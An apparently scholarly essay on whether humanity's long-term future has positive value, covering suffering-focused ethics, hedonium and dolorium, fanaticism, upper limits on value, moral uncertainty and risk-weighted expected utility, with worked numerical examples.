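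Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect agents who think carefully about ethics to have preferences closer to ours than to the opposite of ours, because those agents will have more time, knowledge and intelligence than we do. If values instead drift at random, there are far more ways to be indifferent to what we care about than to want its exact opposite. We should therefore expect powerful agents to rarely aim at what we consider bad.

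Future agents could still cause suffering as a side effect of pursuing other goals. People built factory farms to get meat, not to make animals suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that powerless minds, such as digital workers or simulated people in experiments, could greatly outnumber the agents who create them. But they also expect some agents to create minds designed for bliss, which would produce far more welfare from the same resources than workers designed for a task. Few agents would want to create minds designed for agony.

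Suppose that a universe filled with bliss would be worth 1, and that agents use 1 per cent of all resources for bliss and the other 99 per cent for workers. If a universe filled with these workers would be worth −0.005, the future is worth 0.01 − 0.99 × 0.005, or about 0.005. If a universe filled with them would be worth −0.02, the future is worth about −0.01. The argument therefore requires both that those who create bliss have good intentions and that the workers' lives are not much worse than neutral.

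Wiser descendants might stop settling space if it was going badly. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this possibility adds only a moderate amount of value, because agents good enough to stop would probably have settled space fairly well. They also say that most expected disvalue plausibly comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who wouldn't stop. In one model, they gave the value of the future a 90 per cent confidence interval from −0.9 to 0.9, in arbitrary units, and found that the option to stop added 0.07.

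This concession matters for the em world, where competition could give power to employers who care only about output. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite Christiano's argument that long-run competition favours patience over selfishness, since patient altruists would also gather resources to use later. But according to a published critique of their paper, a patient agent could just as well want paperclips or suffering.

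The critique also questioned their optimism about powerless minds. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to reduce the suffering humans cause would not have foreseen the growth of factory farming. Digital minds may be even harder to sympathise with than chickens. Any civilisation that survives and spreads will probably favour creating more life, so it could act on its considered values and still create a great deal of suffering.

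The universe may already contain suffering that our descendants could relieve, which would give even people who care mainly about suffering a reason to want humanity to survive. To estimate this benefit, Brauner and Grosse-Holz guessed that future agents would spend 40 times as many resources on aims parallel to ours as on anti-parallel ones. The critic thought we could assume a ratio of at most 10, and found that this change alone made the expected harm larger than the expected relief.

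Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more confident about the value of efforts to reduce extinction risk than about the value of the future itself. Leaving aside other civilisations that might use the same resources, they note that such efforts also help prevent smaller disasters, which could make later generations less cooperative and more careless with technology. They roughly estimate this benefit at half that of preventing extinction.

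### A survey of the arguments

*The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis, 2022) gives arguments for and against the view that humanity's expansion into space would have positive value. Many of these arguments come in opposing pairs.

| Subject | Reason for hope | Reason for fear |
|---|---|---|
| History | Violence, oppression, disease and poverty have declined | Humans have a very bad record of harming each other and animals |
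| Intentions | People want good more than bad, and technology gives their wishes more effect | People also want power and status, and some might create minds for war games or revenge |
| Evolution | Selection can favour altruism | Selection tends to produce more suffering than happiness |
| Power | Beings that can suffer may be able to protect themselves | They may be unable to leave or resist |
| Relations between groups | Cooperation benefits those who take part | Groups might threaten to torture minds that their rivals care about |

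Anthis lists replies to most of these arguments. For example, people might deter threats by committing in advance never to give in, and a successful threat needn't be carried out. The decline in violence and poverty mainly concerns humans, so it may be weak evidence of how people will treat small digital minds with no political power.

Anthis then gave each argument a score and combined the scores in different ways, using other people's estimates as well as his own. The total was highly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent and weakly positive 30 per cent. It was almost never highly positive. He concluded that the expected value of human expansion is "not highly positive", and he prioritises improving the quality of the future over increasing its population.

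These percentages show how often different ways of combining subjective scores gave each result, not how likely a good or bad future is. Anthis warns readers not to take such estimates too seriously. Several of the arguments also overlap, so the same evidence is easy to count twice. The survey is better evidence that the sign is uncertain than that it is negative.

The row about power seems the most important for ems, given Caplan's worry that they might be unable to leave their owners.

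### Does pain cost as much to produce as pleasure?

A civilisation that wanted to produce pleasure or pain efficiently could do far better than by creating ordinary lives. In a blog post, Carl Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, used the name "hedonium" for computing hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium" for hardware that does the same for pain. If a civilisation made much of either, the ordinary lives around it would hardly affect the total. For a hedonistic utilitarian, the value of settling the galaxy would be roughly

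(energy spent on hedonium × H) − (energy spent on dolorium × D)

where H is the pleasure that hedonium produces per unit of energy and D is the pain that dolorium produces. Shulman's default assumption was that H equals D, since pleasure and pain seem to make similar demands on awareness, memory and decision-making. Human experience is a poor guide because evolution shaped it. A deadly injury costs an animal far more reproductive success than a single act of sex can gain, so the pain may be stronger than the pleasure. Designers of hedonium could simply set pleasure to its maximum.

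Suppose a future of pure hedonium would be worth 1, and a civilisation devotes 1 per cent of its resources to hedonium and 0.1 per cent to dolorium. If H equals D, and nothing else matters much, the future is worth 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.009. If dolorium instead produces 20 times as much disvalue per unit of resources as hedonium produces value, the future is worth 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01. Under Shulman's assumption that H equals D, even weak benevolence could make the future good.

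One reader thought pain should take fewer resources to produce than pleasure, because far more physical states are deadly than healthy. Shulman answered that evolution linked pain to damage in animals, and that designers of artificial minds needn't copy the link. Another reader argued that hedonium and dolorium would tend to appear together, since a rival's threat to make dolorium would work only if someone powerful cared about it. Both might be rare in a fiercely competitive economy, where agents who spent resources on bliss would be outcompeted. If so, the value of an em world would depend on its ordinary working lives.

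In a reply to Shulman, Simon Knutsson (2017) objected that comparing the energy efficiency of pleasure and pain has no clear meaning until someone defines a unit of each. He likened it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. One possible unit is the smallest difference a subject can notice, but a machine might produce huge numbers of such differences without suffering severely in any sense that matters morally. Knutsson added that hardware for pain might be cheaper to design and build than hardware for pleasure, even if both used the same energy to run.

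Efficiency is also different from intensity, since hardware that produced the most total pleasure might do so through many mild experiences. Magnus Vinding raised a further doubt in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection*: on some Epicurean views, the absence of pain is the limit of pleasure, so there is no positive state to match the worst suffering. Someone who holds such a view would not count hedonium as a benefit, however little energy it used.

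### How much suffering can happiness outweigh?

People who agree about how much pleasure and pain a future contains can still disagree about its value. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give special priority to preventing suffering. Some of these views weight suffering more than happiness by a fixed factor, while others hold that no amount of happiness can outweigh the worst suffering.

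The earlier em world had ten trillion ems with a welfare of 1 each. Suppose it also has ten billion tormented ems with a welfare of −100 each, or one for every thousand of the others. The happy ems have a total welfare of 10^13 and the tormented ones −10^12.

| View | Value of the em world | Compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering and happiness count equally | 10^13 − 10^12 = 9 × 10^12 | Better |
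| Suffering counts 5 times as much | 10^13 − 5 × 10^12 = 5 × 10^12 | Better |
| Suffering counts 20 times as much | 10^13 − 20 × 10^12 = −10^13 | Worse |
| Nothing outweighs a life at −100 | No amount of happiness is enough | Worse |

If suffering and happiness count equally, this world is nine times as good as one with ten billion people at 100 and no suffering. Philosophers call this kind of result the very repugnant conclusion, because a vast number of barely good lives outweigh both the torment of billions and the loss of a wonderful world. Counting suffering more heavily, by any fixed weight, only raises the number of mildly happy ems needed to reach the same conclusion.

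The view in the last row avoids it. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen calls this view lexical threshold negative utilitarianism. On this view, some level of suffering over a lifetime is so bad that no amount of well-being in other people's lives can make up for it. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) showed that this follows from premises many people find plausible.

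The argument starts with a happy population of any size. One premise is that creating these people along with enough slightly bad lives, say at −1, is worse than creating nobody. The other is that some number of people in torment, say a million at −100, is worse than any number of lives at −1. Creating the happy people along with the million in torment is then worse than creating them along with the slightly bad lives. Given some structural principles, such as transitivity, it is also worse than creating nobody, so no number of happy people can make up for the million in torment.

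A total utilitarian would reject the premise about torment. On the total view, a hundred million lives at −1 are as bad as a million at −100, and more lives at −1 would be worse. Many people find that hard to believe, but the threshold also has an odd consequence. If it lies between −99 and −100, enough happiness could outweigh a trillion lives at −99 but not a sufficiently large group at −100, even though the two levels are almost the same.

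Negative utilitarians who simply add up suffering and ignore happiness have a different problem. If everyone in an enormous paradise suffers one pinprick, the pinpricks could add up to more suffering than a small hell contains, and these utilitarians would have to call the hell better. *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2023) includes a response to this "near-perfect paradise vs. small hell" objection. A threshold view can avoid the problem by treating extreme suffering as worse than any number of pinpricks.

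Intuitions about these trades are unreliable. Anthis notes that when people imagine weighing days of intense pleasure against days of intense pain, the worst experiences tend to seem larger than the best. Shulman suspects that this is partly because nobody has felt pleasure as intense as hedonium might provide. The critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggests a bias in the other direction, since a species that didn't think life was worth the suffering would be less likely to survive and reproduce.

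### Extinction, goo or an em world?

In the example at the start, the em world was better than extinction if the chance of the terrible version was below about 2 per cent. Suppose the −0.5 consists entirely of suffering and the 0.01 entirely of happiness. If suffering counts five times as much as happiness, the terrible version is worth −2.5 and the threshold falls to 0.01/2.51, or 0.4 per cent. Views that limit how much good a future can contain, but not how much harm, could lower the threshold further.

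The threshold view ranks extinction above any em world that contains enough suffering of the worst kind. But a large human future would probably contain that much too, even if most people were very happy. Someone who accepts the view therefore can't set the em world below zero and leave K at 0.1. If avoiding such suffering also takes priority in gambles, even a tiny chance of it could outweigh any chance of paradise. The view would then violate the continuity condition, and the scale from 0 to 1 would no longer apply.

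Grey goo avoids most of these risks if the machines feel nothing. Someone who thinks wild animals' lives contain more suffering than enjoyment might prefer it to quiet extinction, which would leave the animals alive. That person would still have to count the suffering the goo caused as it consumed the animals. If suffering counts for more than happiness, the small chance that the machines are conscious also becomes more worrying, because equally likely good and bad lives no longer cancel out.

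Preferring extinction to a possible future is very different from trying to cause extinction. The critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz rejects any such attempt because it would violate the values of almost everyone else, could cause lesser catastrophes that make the future worse, and would discredit efforts to reduce suffering. Trying to prevent the worst futures has none of these drawbacks, and people who disagree about extinction can support it together. In the first example, cutting the chance of the terrible version from 5 to 1 per cent would raise the em world's value from −0.0155 to 0.0049.

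## What changes if value has an upper limit, or if we are unsure whether it has?

Many of the figures so far rest on a linear view, on which the value people can achieve grows in proportion to the resources they use well. This is why a galaxy full of ideal lives scored only one 20-billionth. A linear view also has implications about gambles that many people find absurd, and the usual way to avoid these implications is to say that value has an upper limit. Such a limit can raise the residual value R from almost 0 to almost 1.

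### A tiny chance of almost everything

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guarantee of their common-sense utopia, a happy and free civilisation confined to our solar system, with a gamble that has a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that a civilisation from Earth could reach about 10^22 star systems. On a linear view, a utopia in one of them is therefore worth at most about 10^−22 times as much as a near-best future. The gamble is worth about 10^−5 times as much as a near-best future, or 10^17 times as much as the utopia. On this view, the gamble is better, even though it almost certainly ends in extinction.

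In their illustrative table, Moorhouse and MacAskill gave this utopia a value of 0.0001, which is too high to produce this result. At that value, the guarantee would be worth ten times as much as the gamble.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2022, *In Defense of Fanaticism*) calls the general principle behind such choices fanaticism. It is the claim that for any modest good v, and any probability ε above zero, some finite good V is so large that a chance ε of V is better than v for certain. If value has no limit, anyone who maximises expected value must accept this claim, because a chance ε of any V above v/ε has an expected value greater than v. If value can't exceed some limit L, they must reject it, because a chance ε of any good is worth at most εL, which is less than v when ε is small enough.

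In Wilkinson's main example, a donor has $2,000 to give to charity. The money could buy bednets that would certainly save one person from dying of malaria. It could instead fund research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future and might let blissful minds exist forever. Because an infinite number of lives would be at stake, a linear view implies that the donor should fund the research and let the person with malaria die, even if the donation had only a 1 in 10^100 chance of making the research succeed.

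### The devil's trades

Fanaticism is harder to reject than these examples suggest. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each trade seems well worth making, because it multiplies the reward by ten and cuts the chance of getting it by only 0.1 per cent. The person dies that night after making 50,000 trades, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

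Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- A reckless theory would give up any certain good for a tiny enough chance of a sufficiently large one. This is almost the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism.
- A timid theory sometimes refuses to accept a slightly lower chance of success, however much larger the reward becomes.
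- A non-transitive theory says that each trade is an improvement but denies that the last ticket is better than the first.

The scale from 0 to 1 needs transitivity, so anyone who uses it must choose between recklessness and timidity. A theory that maximises expected value is reckless if the value of the good in question has no upper limit, and timid if it has one.

Timidity has strange results even when no probability is small. Suppose 10^10 years of happy life would take someone extremely close to the limit. One coin toss offers them 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another offers 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. A timid view can prefer the first because the extra happy years add less value than the extra second of misery takes away.

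Recklessness also causes a different problem. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Each result adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Judged by expected value, the gamble is therefore better than every result it could produce. Someone who maximizes expected value would want to exchange whatever they won for another go. Beckstead and Thomas prove that reckless theories face a version of this problem even if they don't use expected value.

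A reckless theory is also likely to prioritise infinite rewards over finite ones, even when the infinite rewards are very improbable. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are nearly certain that nobody can ever create infinite value. They could use their resources to build a wonderful finite civilisation, but under a reckless theory they should spend nearly everything on research into infinite value as long as they have any doubt that it is impossible.

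### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson argues that we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. He distrusts the intuition against it because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

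This evidence explains why someone might wrongly ignore a chance of 1 in 100,000. It gives less reason to doubt the judgement of someone who has thought about the two futures, understands the numbers and still prefers the guarantee.

The philosopher Bradley Monton defends that person on the grounds that we only live once. He argues that maximising expected value works well for someone who makes many similar choices, since gains and losses average out, but no one lives long enough for this to happen with bets that have a tiny chance of success. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so some of their fanatical bets will eventually succeed even if most fail. This reply is reasonable when the choice is about $2,000, but much weaker when humanity bets its own existence, because losing leaves no one to try again. Wilkinson suggests in a footnote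 that the world may contain infinitely many decision-makers, but then the averaging depends on civilisations we will never meet.

One of his arguments for fanaticism resembles the devil's trades. He admits that someone could resist this argument by denying that a larger reward can always make up for a slightly smaller chance. He thinks his other arguments are stronger, including one that people who reject fanaticism must let remote events, such as those in ancient Egypt, affect what they should do now. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, adds that nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism without giving up one of three plausible claims: that betterness is never circular, that a minimal dominance principle holds, and that any outcome could be better or worse than it is.

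### How a limit changes residual value

Let x be the amount of good in a future, as a share of the most that all accessible resources could produce. On the linear view, its value is x. A simple view with a limit is

V(x) = 1 − exp(−x/0.001)

The value rises steeply at first, reaches 0.63 when x is 0.001, and then flattens out just below 1.

An em world might use every accessible resource but produce only 1 per cent as much good as the best use would, so x = 0.01. Its value is then 0.01 on the linear view and 1 − exp(−10), or about 0.99995, on the view with a limit. If the typical catastrophe is an em world like this, R is almost 0 on one view and almost 1 on the other.

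An upper limit changes which efforts are worthwhile. The earlier choice was between a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible future, with an em world otherwise, and an 11 per cent chance, with extinction otherwise. With the limit, the first option is worth almost 1 and the second is still worth 0.11. Preventing extinction would gain nearly everything, and turning this em world into the best feasible future would add less than 0.0001. If the em world contained nothing bad, someone who held this view would have no reason to call it an existential catastrophe.

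Even with the limit in this formula, the gamble at the start of the section is worth far more than a utopia in one solar system. The utopia has an x of about 10^−22 and a value of about 10^−19, while the gamble is worth 10^−5. To give the utopia a value of 0.8, we would have to replace 0.001 in the formula with about 6 × 10^−23. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that the limit can't be too low either. If today's world were already close to it, the long-term future could add little value, and preventing extinction for the sake of that future would be less important.

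### Counting good and bad separately

Most large futures would contain some bad as well as good. We can subtract the bad from the good and apply the curve to the difference, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call joint aggregation. Or we can apply one curve to the good and another to the bad, and then subtract. They find the second method more natural.

Suppose the em world again has an x of 0.01, but some of its resources go to the worst possible use, which does as much harm per unit as the best use does good. The table uses the same curve for good and harm, except in the last column, where harm grows in proportion to the resources that cause it.

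| Share of resources put to the worst use | Joint | Separate, with a limit on badness | Separate, with no limit on badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −9.00 |
| 0.02 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −19.00 |

Suppose the em world puts a thousandth of its resources to the worst use. If we count good and bad jointly, it loses almost no value, because the good still outweighs the bad by ten to one. If we count them separately, the bad subtracts 1 − exp(−1), or about 0.63, and more good can't make up for this because the good is already so close to its limit. Someone who counts separately would care much more about removing the last of the suffering than about creating more happiness.

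The effect is more extreme when the upper limit is lower. Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that one happy solar system is enough to get more than halfway to the limit. Then a future with 10^22 happy solar systems loses more than half of all achievable value if it also contains one solar system's worth of misery. On this view, a very good future is easy to achieve only for a civilisation that has eliminated nearly everything bad, although limits seem at first to make it easy.

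Joint counting avoids this problem but makes value change suddenly when good and bad are nearly equal. In the table, cutting the share put to the worst use from 0.01 to 0.009 would raise the em world's value from 0 to 0.63. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of equally bad things, which together are worth nothing. If a single happy solar system would be a near-best future by itself, adding one to this universe would make the whole almost as good as possible. It seems wrong that such a small addition could make so much difference.

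The third column has another problem. The value stays at about zero when the share rises from 0.01 to 0.02, or even to a half, because good and bad have both reached their limits. A universe with half its resources devoted to torment would then be no worse than extinction.

### What if badness has no limit?

This suggests that we should limit goodness but leave badness unlimited, and a case in *Beyond Existential Risk* supports doing so. In this case, all the resources of the solar system will support beings who live very long lives in agony. A new technology might painlessly prevent this future, but if it fails, there will be ten times as many of these beings. However bad such a future already is, we can imagine one twice as bad. Making it ten times bigger does seem to make it about ten times worse, even though a wonderful society may not become ten times better when it grows by that much.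 If so, we should use the technology only if it has more than a 90 per cent chance of working.

If badness has no limit but goodness has one, survival can easily have negative expected value. On the curve used above, the best feasible future is worth 1 and a universe devoted entirely to the worst use is worth −1,000. Even if survival would otherwise guarantee the best future, a chance of about 1 in 1,000 of the worst would cancel out its value. If the limit on goodness is so low that one happy solar system nearly reaches it, the worst future is over 10^22 times as bad as the best is good, so a 1 in 10^22 chance of the worst would cancel out the best. *Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that promoting human extinction might then be one of the best things to do.

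People who adopt this view to escape fanaticism about good outcomes still have to accept fanaticism about bad ones. They will refuse to risk a good future for a tiny chance of a much better one, but they will give up a good future to avoid a tiny chance of something terrible. Beckstead and Thomas say that recklessness about bad outcomes is roughly as counterintuitive as recklessness about good ones. They find timidity about bad outcomes even harder to defend, because it means risking vastly more misery to make misery slightly less likely.

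### Does our future matter less if aliens are happy?

If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, how much good we can do depends on how much value already exists. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that helping hundreds of millions of very poor people would have only trivial value because things went well long ago in remote galaxies. They also show that a timid theory can fail to prefer a large chance of creating many lives to a trillionth of that chance of creating a trillionth as many. This can happen if the first option would succeed only when a distant galaxy was already full of people.

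Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a limit on the universe's value would also make little practical difference. The universe probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, so humanity can change its total value only slightly. Over such a small range, a smooth curve is almost a straight line, so we should treat value as linear. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes the same argument, citing work by Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas on large worlds.

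Whether it succeeds depends on the shape of the curve. On the curve x/(x + 0.001), the em world would be worth about 0.91 if humanity were alone. But if other civilisations have produced a thousand times as much good as humanity ever could, the em world adds only 1 per cent as much value as the best feasible future would, so its value on our scale falls back to 0.01.

On the exponential curve, however, the good that already exists reduces the value of everything we might add by the same factor. The em world still adds 0.99995 times as much as the best feasible future, and every choice between gambles stays the same. The tanh function, which *Beyond Existential Risk* gives as an example of a curve with a limit, behaves in almost the same way once the value of the universe is close to the limit. The argument for treating value as linear is sound for any smooth curve only if the limit is so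 high that the value of the whole universe is far below it.

The exponential curve avoids the argument, but in this example it makes our contribution worth exp(−1,000,000) times as much as it would be in an otherwise empty universe. Someone unsure whether other civilisations exist would have to base almost every decision on the possibility that they don't, even if that was very unlikely. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case in which historians in a utopia report a happy past but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. A modest benefit for everyone would add almost nothing if the historians are right, so the best choice might be to help a few people in a way that works only if there was a conspiracy.

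We could avoid these problems by ignoring distant civilisations and applying the upper limit only to the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this view can lead us to choose a prospect that is worse by the view's own standard of what makes a universe good. They don't give an example, but one is easy to construct. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether aliens produce 10 units of good or none, and we choose between two actions.

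| | Aliens produce 10 | Aliens produce 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Total if we choose A | 10 + 5 = 15 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Total if we choose B | 10 + 0 = 10 | 0 + 15 = 15 |

Actions A and B each give a 50 per cent chance of a total value of 15. Otherwise, A gives 5 and B gives 10, so B is better for the universe. But suppose we value only our own contribution, y, using the curve 1 − exp(−y/5). A is worth 0.63 because we certainly contribute 5. B is worth 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.48, because we have a 50 per cent chance of contributing 15 and otherwise contribute nothing. We would therefore choose A to be sure that humanity makes a difference, even though it is worse for the universe.

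### Limits set by physics

Physics may limit value whether or not ethics does. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that the value our decisions can affect is finite unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. If the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year for 100,000 years, it would become about 10^860 times as large. In that time, nothing from Earth could travel beyond the Milky Way and its nearest neighbours. Even if we instantly turned the galaxy's entire mass into people who each produced a million dollars of value a year, growth over the 100,000 years would average only about 0.08 per cent a year.

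Nothing travels faster than light, so the region of space we can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than exponential growth. Sandberg and Manheim argue that value in a broader sense is limited too, because a finite region with a finite amount of matter can be in only finitely many states, and the best of these can be only finitely better than the worst.

Even with a physical limit, the linear view still implies taking the original gamble, since 10^22 star systems are more than enough to justify it. But the limit weakens the argument from the devil's trades. If we start with a utopia in one solar system and increase its size tenfold with each trade, we run out of star systems after 22 trades. If each trade reduces the chance of success by 0.1 per cent, the chance after all 22 is still 0.999^22, or about 98 per cent. To bring it down to 0.001 per cent in 22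 trades, each would have to reduce it by about 41 per cent. Someone can consistently accept trades with the smaller reduction and refuse those with the larger one, although the linear view implies accepting both.

Sandberg and Manheim accept that there is a very small chance that physics allows infinite value, but suggest that it may be irrelevant to our decisions. That chance is harder to dismiss under a fanatical theory, which gives enormous weight to chances of this kind.

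### Averaging moral views

There are serious objections both to linear views and to views with limits, so it is reasonable to be unsure which is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who gives equal credence to three utilitarian views. One sets no limits on value, one limits both goodness and badness, and one limits only goodness. If extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future 1 on every view, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is

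(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.53

Their text gives 54 per cent, but the numbers in their table average to 0.533.

This average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views. Nothing in the views requires this. Multiplying every value on one view by ten would not change which choices are best on that view, but it would give the view ten times as much influence on the average.

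Whether we should take the original gamble depends on how we compare value across the two views. Suppose we are unsure between a linear view, on which the utopia is worth 10^−22 times as much as the best feasible future, and a view with an upper limit, on which it is worth 0.8 times as much. If both views value the best feasible future at 1, we should take the gamble only if we are more than 99.998 per cent confident in the linear view. If both views instead value the utopia at 0.8, the best feasible future is worth 0.8 × 10^22 on the linear view, and we should take the gamble if our confidence in that view is above about 1 in 10^17.

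Beckstead and Thomas assume that we treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and maximise an expected value. They also assume that we prefer A to B if A is at least as good on every view we find possible and better on some view. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that our overall scale is a weighted sum of the scales of the separate views. If one of those scales has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so any credence in a reckless view makes us reckless. The weights still matter in a finite universe, though. If we set the value of the best future at 1 on both views, a small credence in the linear view would not make us take this particular gamble.

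### Which scale should the views share?

Moorhouse and MacAskill test several common scales on a choice between two policies. The safety-focused policy gives a 5 per cent chance of the best future, a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The upside-focused policy gives a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia. If we take the dystopia to be the worst feasible future, the views value the policies like this:

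| View | Common-sense utopia | Worst feasible future | Safety-focused policy | Upside-focused policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Limits on goodness and badness | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Limit on goodness only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999.3 |

Averaging these numbers gives 0.53 for safety and about −333 for upside, so the upside-focused policy looks far worse than extinction. Almost all of the negative value comes from the last view, on which a 10 per cent chance of the worst future counts as a loss of 1,000.

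We get the opposite answer if we compare the views in pairs, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest. The view with no limits and the view that limits only goodness agree about choices that involve only bad things, so it seems natural to give the worst future the same value, −10,000, on both. The two views with limits agree about good things, so we leave their best future at 1. We then have to multiply every value on the view with no limits by 10,000. The average is now about 167 for safety and 1,667 for upside.

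| What the views are assumed to agree on | Safety | Upside | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 | Safety |
| The gap between extinction and the worst future | 0.27 | 0.37 | Upside |
| The gap between the worst and best futures | 0.14 | 0.17 | Upside |
| The pairwise comparisons | 167 | 1,667 | Upside |

Each row has its own unit, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. Moorhouse and MacAskill also tried a scale that makes value vary by the same amount across possible futures on every view. On that scale, the two policies were almost equal, with safety slightly ahead.

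They reject any scale that depends on the best or worst feasible future. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On the linear view, this made the best feasible future more than a billion times better. If we still set the value of that future at 1, the good we can do on Earth becomes less than a billionth as important on the linear view as it was before, so the view loses almost all its influence over ordinary choices. It is hard to see why a discovery about the size of the universe should reduce the view's influence in this way.

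That is a good objection to the scale behind the figure of 0.53. The pairwise method also has a problem, because it gives more influence to views on which more is at stake. *Beyond Existential Risk* mentions a simpler method with the same problem, which scales the views so that they all agree on the size of some small difference, such as how much worse the world would be if someone stubbed a toe. With either method, a view that we think very unlikely might determine the result, as with the ever more extreme hypotheses about the best use of resources.

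We could follow the view we find most likely instead of averaging across views. Philosophers call this rule My Favourite Theory. It prevents an unlikely view from determining our decisions. But if we find two views almost equally likely, a very slight change of mind can reverse every decision on which the two views disagree.

The choice of scale matters just as much for the value of a damaged future. One example is the em world that uses all accessible resources at 1 per cent efficiency and contains nothing bad. If we give equal probability to the linear view and to V = 1 − exp(−x/0.001), and set the value of the best feasible future at 1 on both, the em world has an expected value of (0.01 + 0.99995) ÷ 2, or about 0.505.

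Now suppose that the two views agree about the value of very small amounts of good. Value on the linear view is then x/0.001, which makes the best feasible future worth 1,000 and the em world worth 10. On the view with a limit, they are worth about 1 each. Averaging the two views gives 500.5 for the best feasible future and 5.5 for the em world, so the em world has just under 1.1 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. It would need 1.1 per cent to change the earlier choice between a 10 and an 11 per cent chance of the best future.

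## Should value be added across lives and weighted by probability at all?

Averaging the two views means multiplying values by probabilities, whichever scale they share. Most of the earlier calculations also added up the welfare of everyone in a future. Someone who rejects either step can't rely on the earlier figures for the em world, and may not be able to give it a figure at all.

### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

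Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve, she will certainly see 49 new species. At another, she has a 50 per cent chance of seeing 100 and will otherwise see none. The second has the higher expected value, 50 to 49, but Pettigrew thinks she could reasonably choose the first because she cares more about avoiding the worst outcome than expected value allows. Diminishing returns can't explain this choice, since she enjoys the hundredth new species as much as the first.

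The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that permits this, called risk-weighted expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out the formula. We rank the outcomes from worst to best and start with the value of the worst, u₁. We then add each step up to the next outcome, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. With three outcomes, this gives

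u₁ + r(p₂ + p₃)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂)

The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. It never decreases, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², a 50 per cent chance of doing better counts as only 25 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance as 1 per cent.

Suppose that survival leads to the best feasible future with a probability of 10 per cent, to an em world worth 0.01 with a probability of 85 per cent, and to a terrible future worth −1 with a probability of 5 per cent. The expected value is

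0.1 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.01 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.0585

With r(p) = p², the risk-weighted value is

−1 + 0.95² × 1.01 + 0.1² × 0.99 ≈ −0.079

Squaring the probabilities cuts the weight of the best future from 10 per cent to 1 per cent and nearly doubles the weight of the terrible one. Two people could therefore agree on every value and probability here and still disagree about whether survival ranks above or below extinction.

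The value of the em world also matters more to the person who squares the probabilities. If the em world were worth nothing, survival would still have a positive expected value, but for this person survival is better than extinction only if the em world is worth more than about 0.098.

### Would a risk-averse person favour extinction?

Pettigrew applies this theory to humanity's future. His unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy human life. In the long futures, the population stays at about ten billion for a billion years. The last column below gives the weight of each future when r(p) = p^1.5, which is less cautious than squaring p.

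| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 3.2 × 10^−8 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | About 99% | About 0.985 |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | About 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1.5 × 10^−7 |

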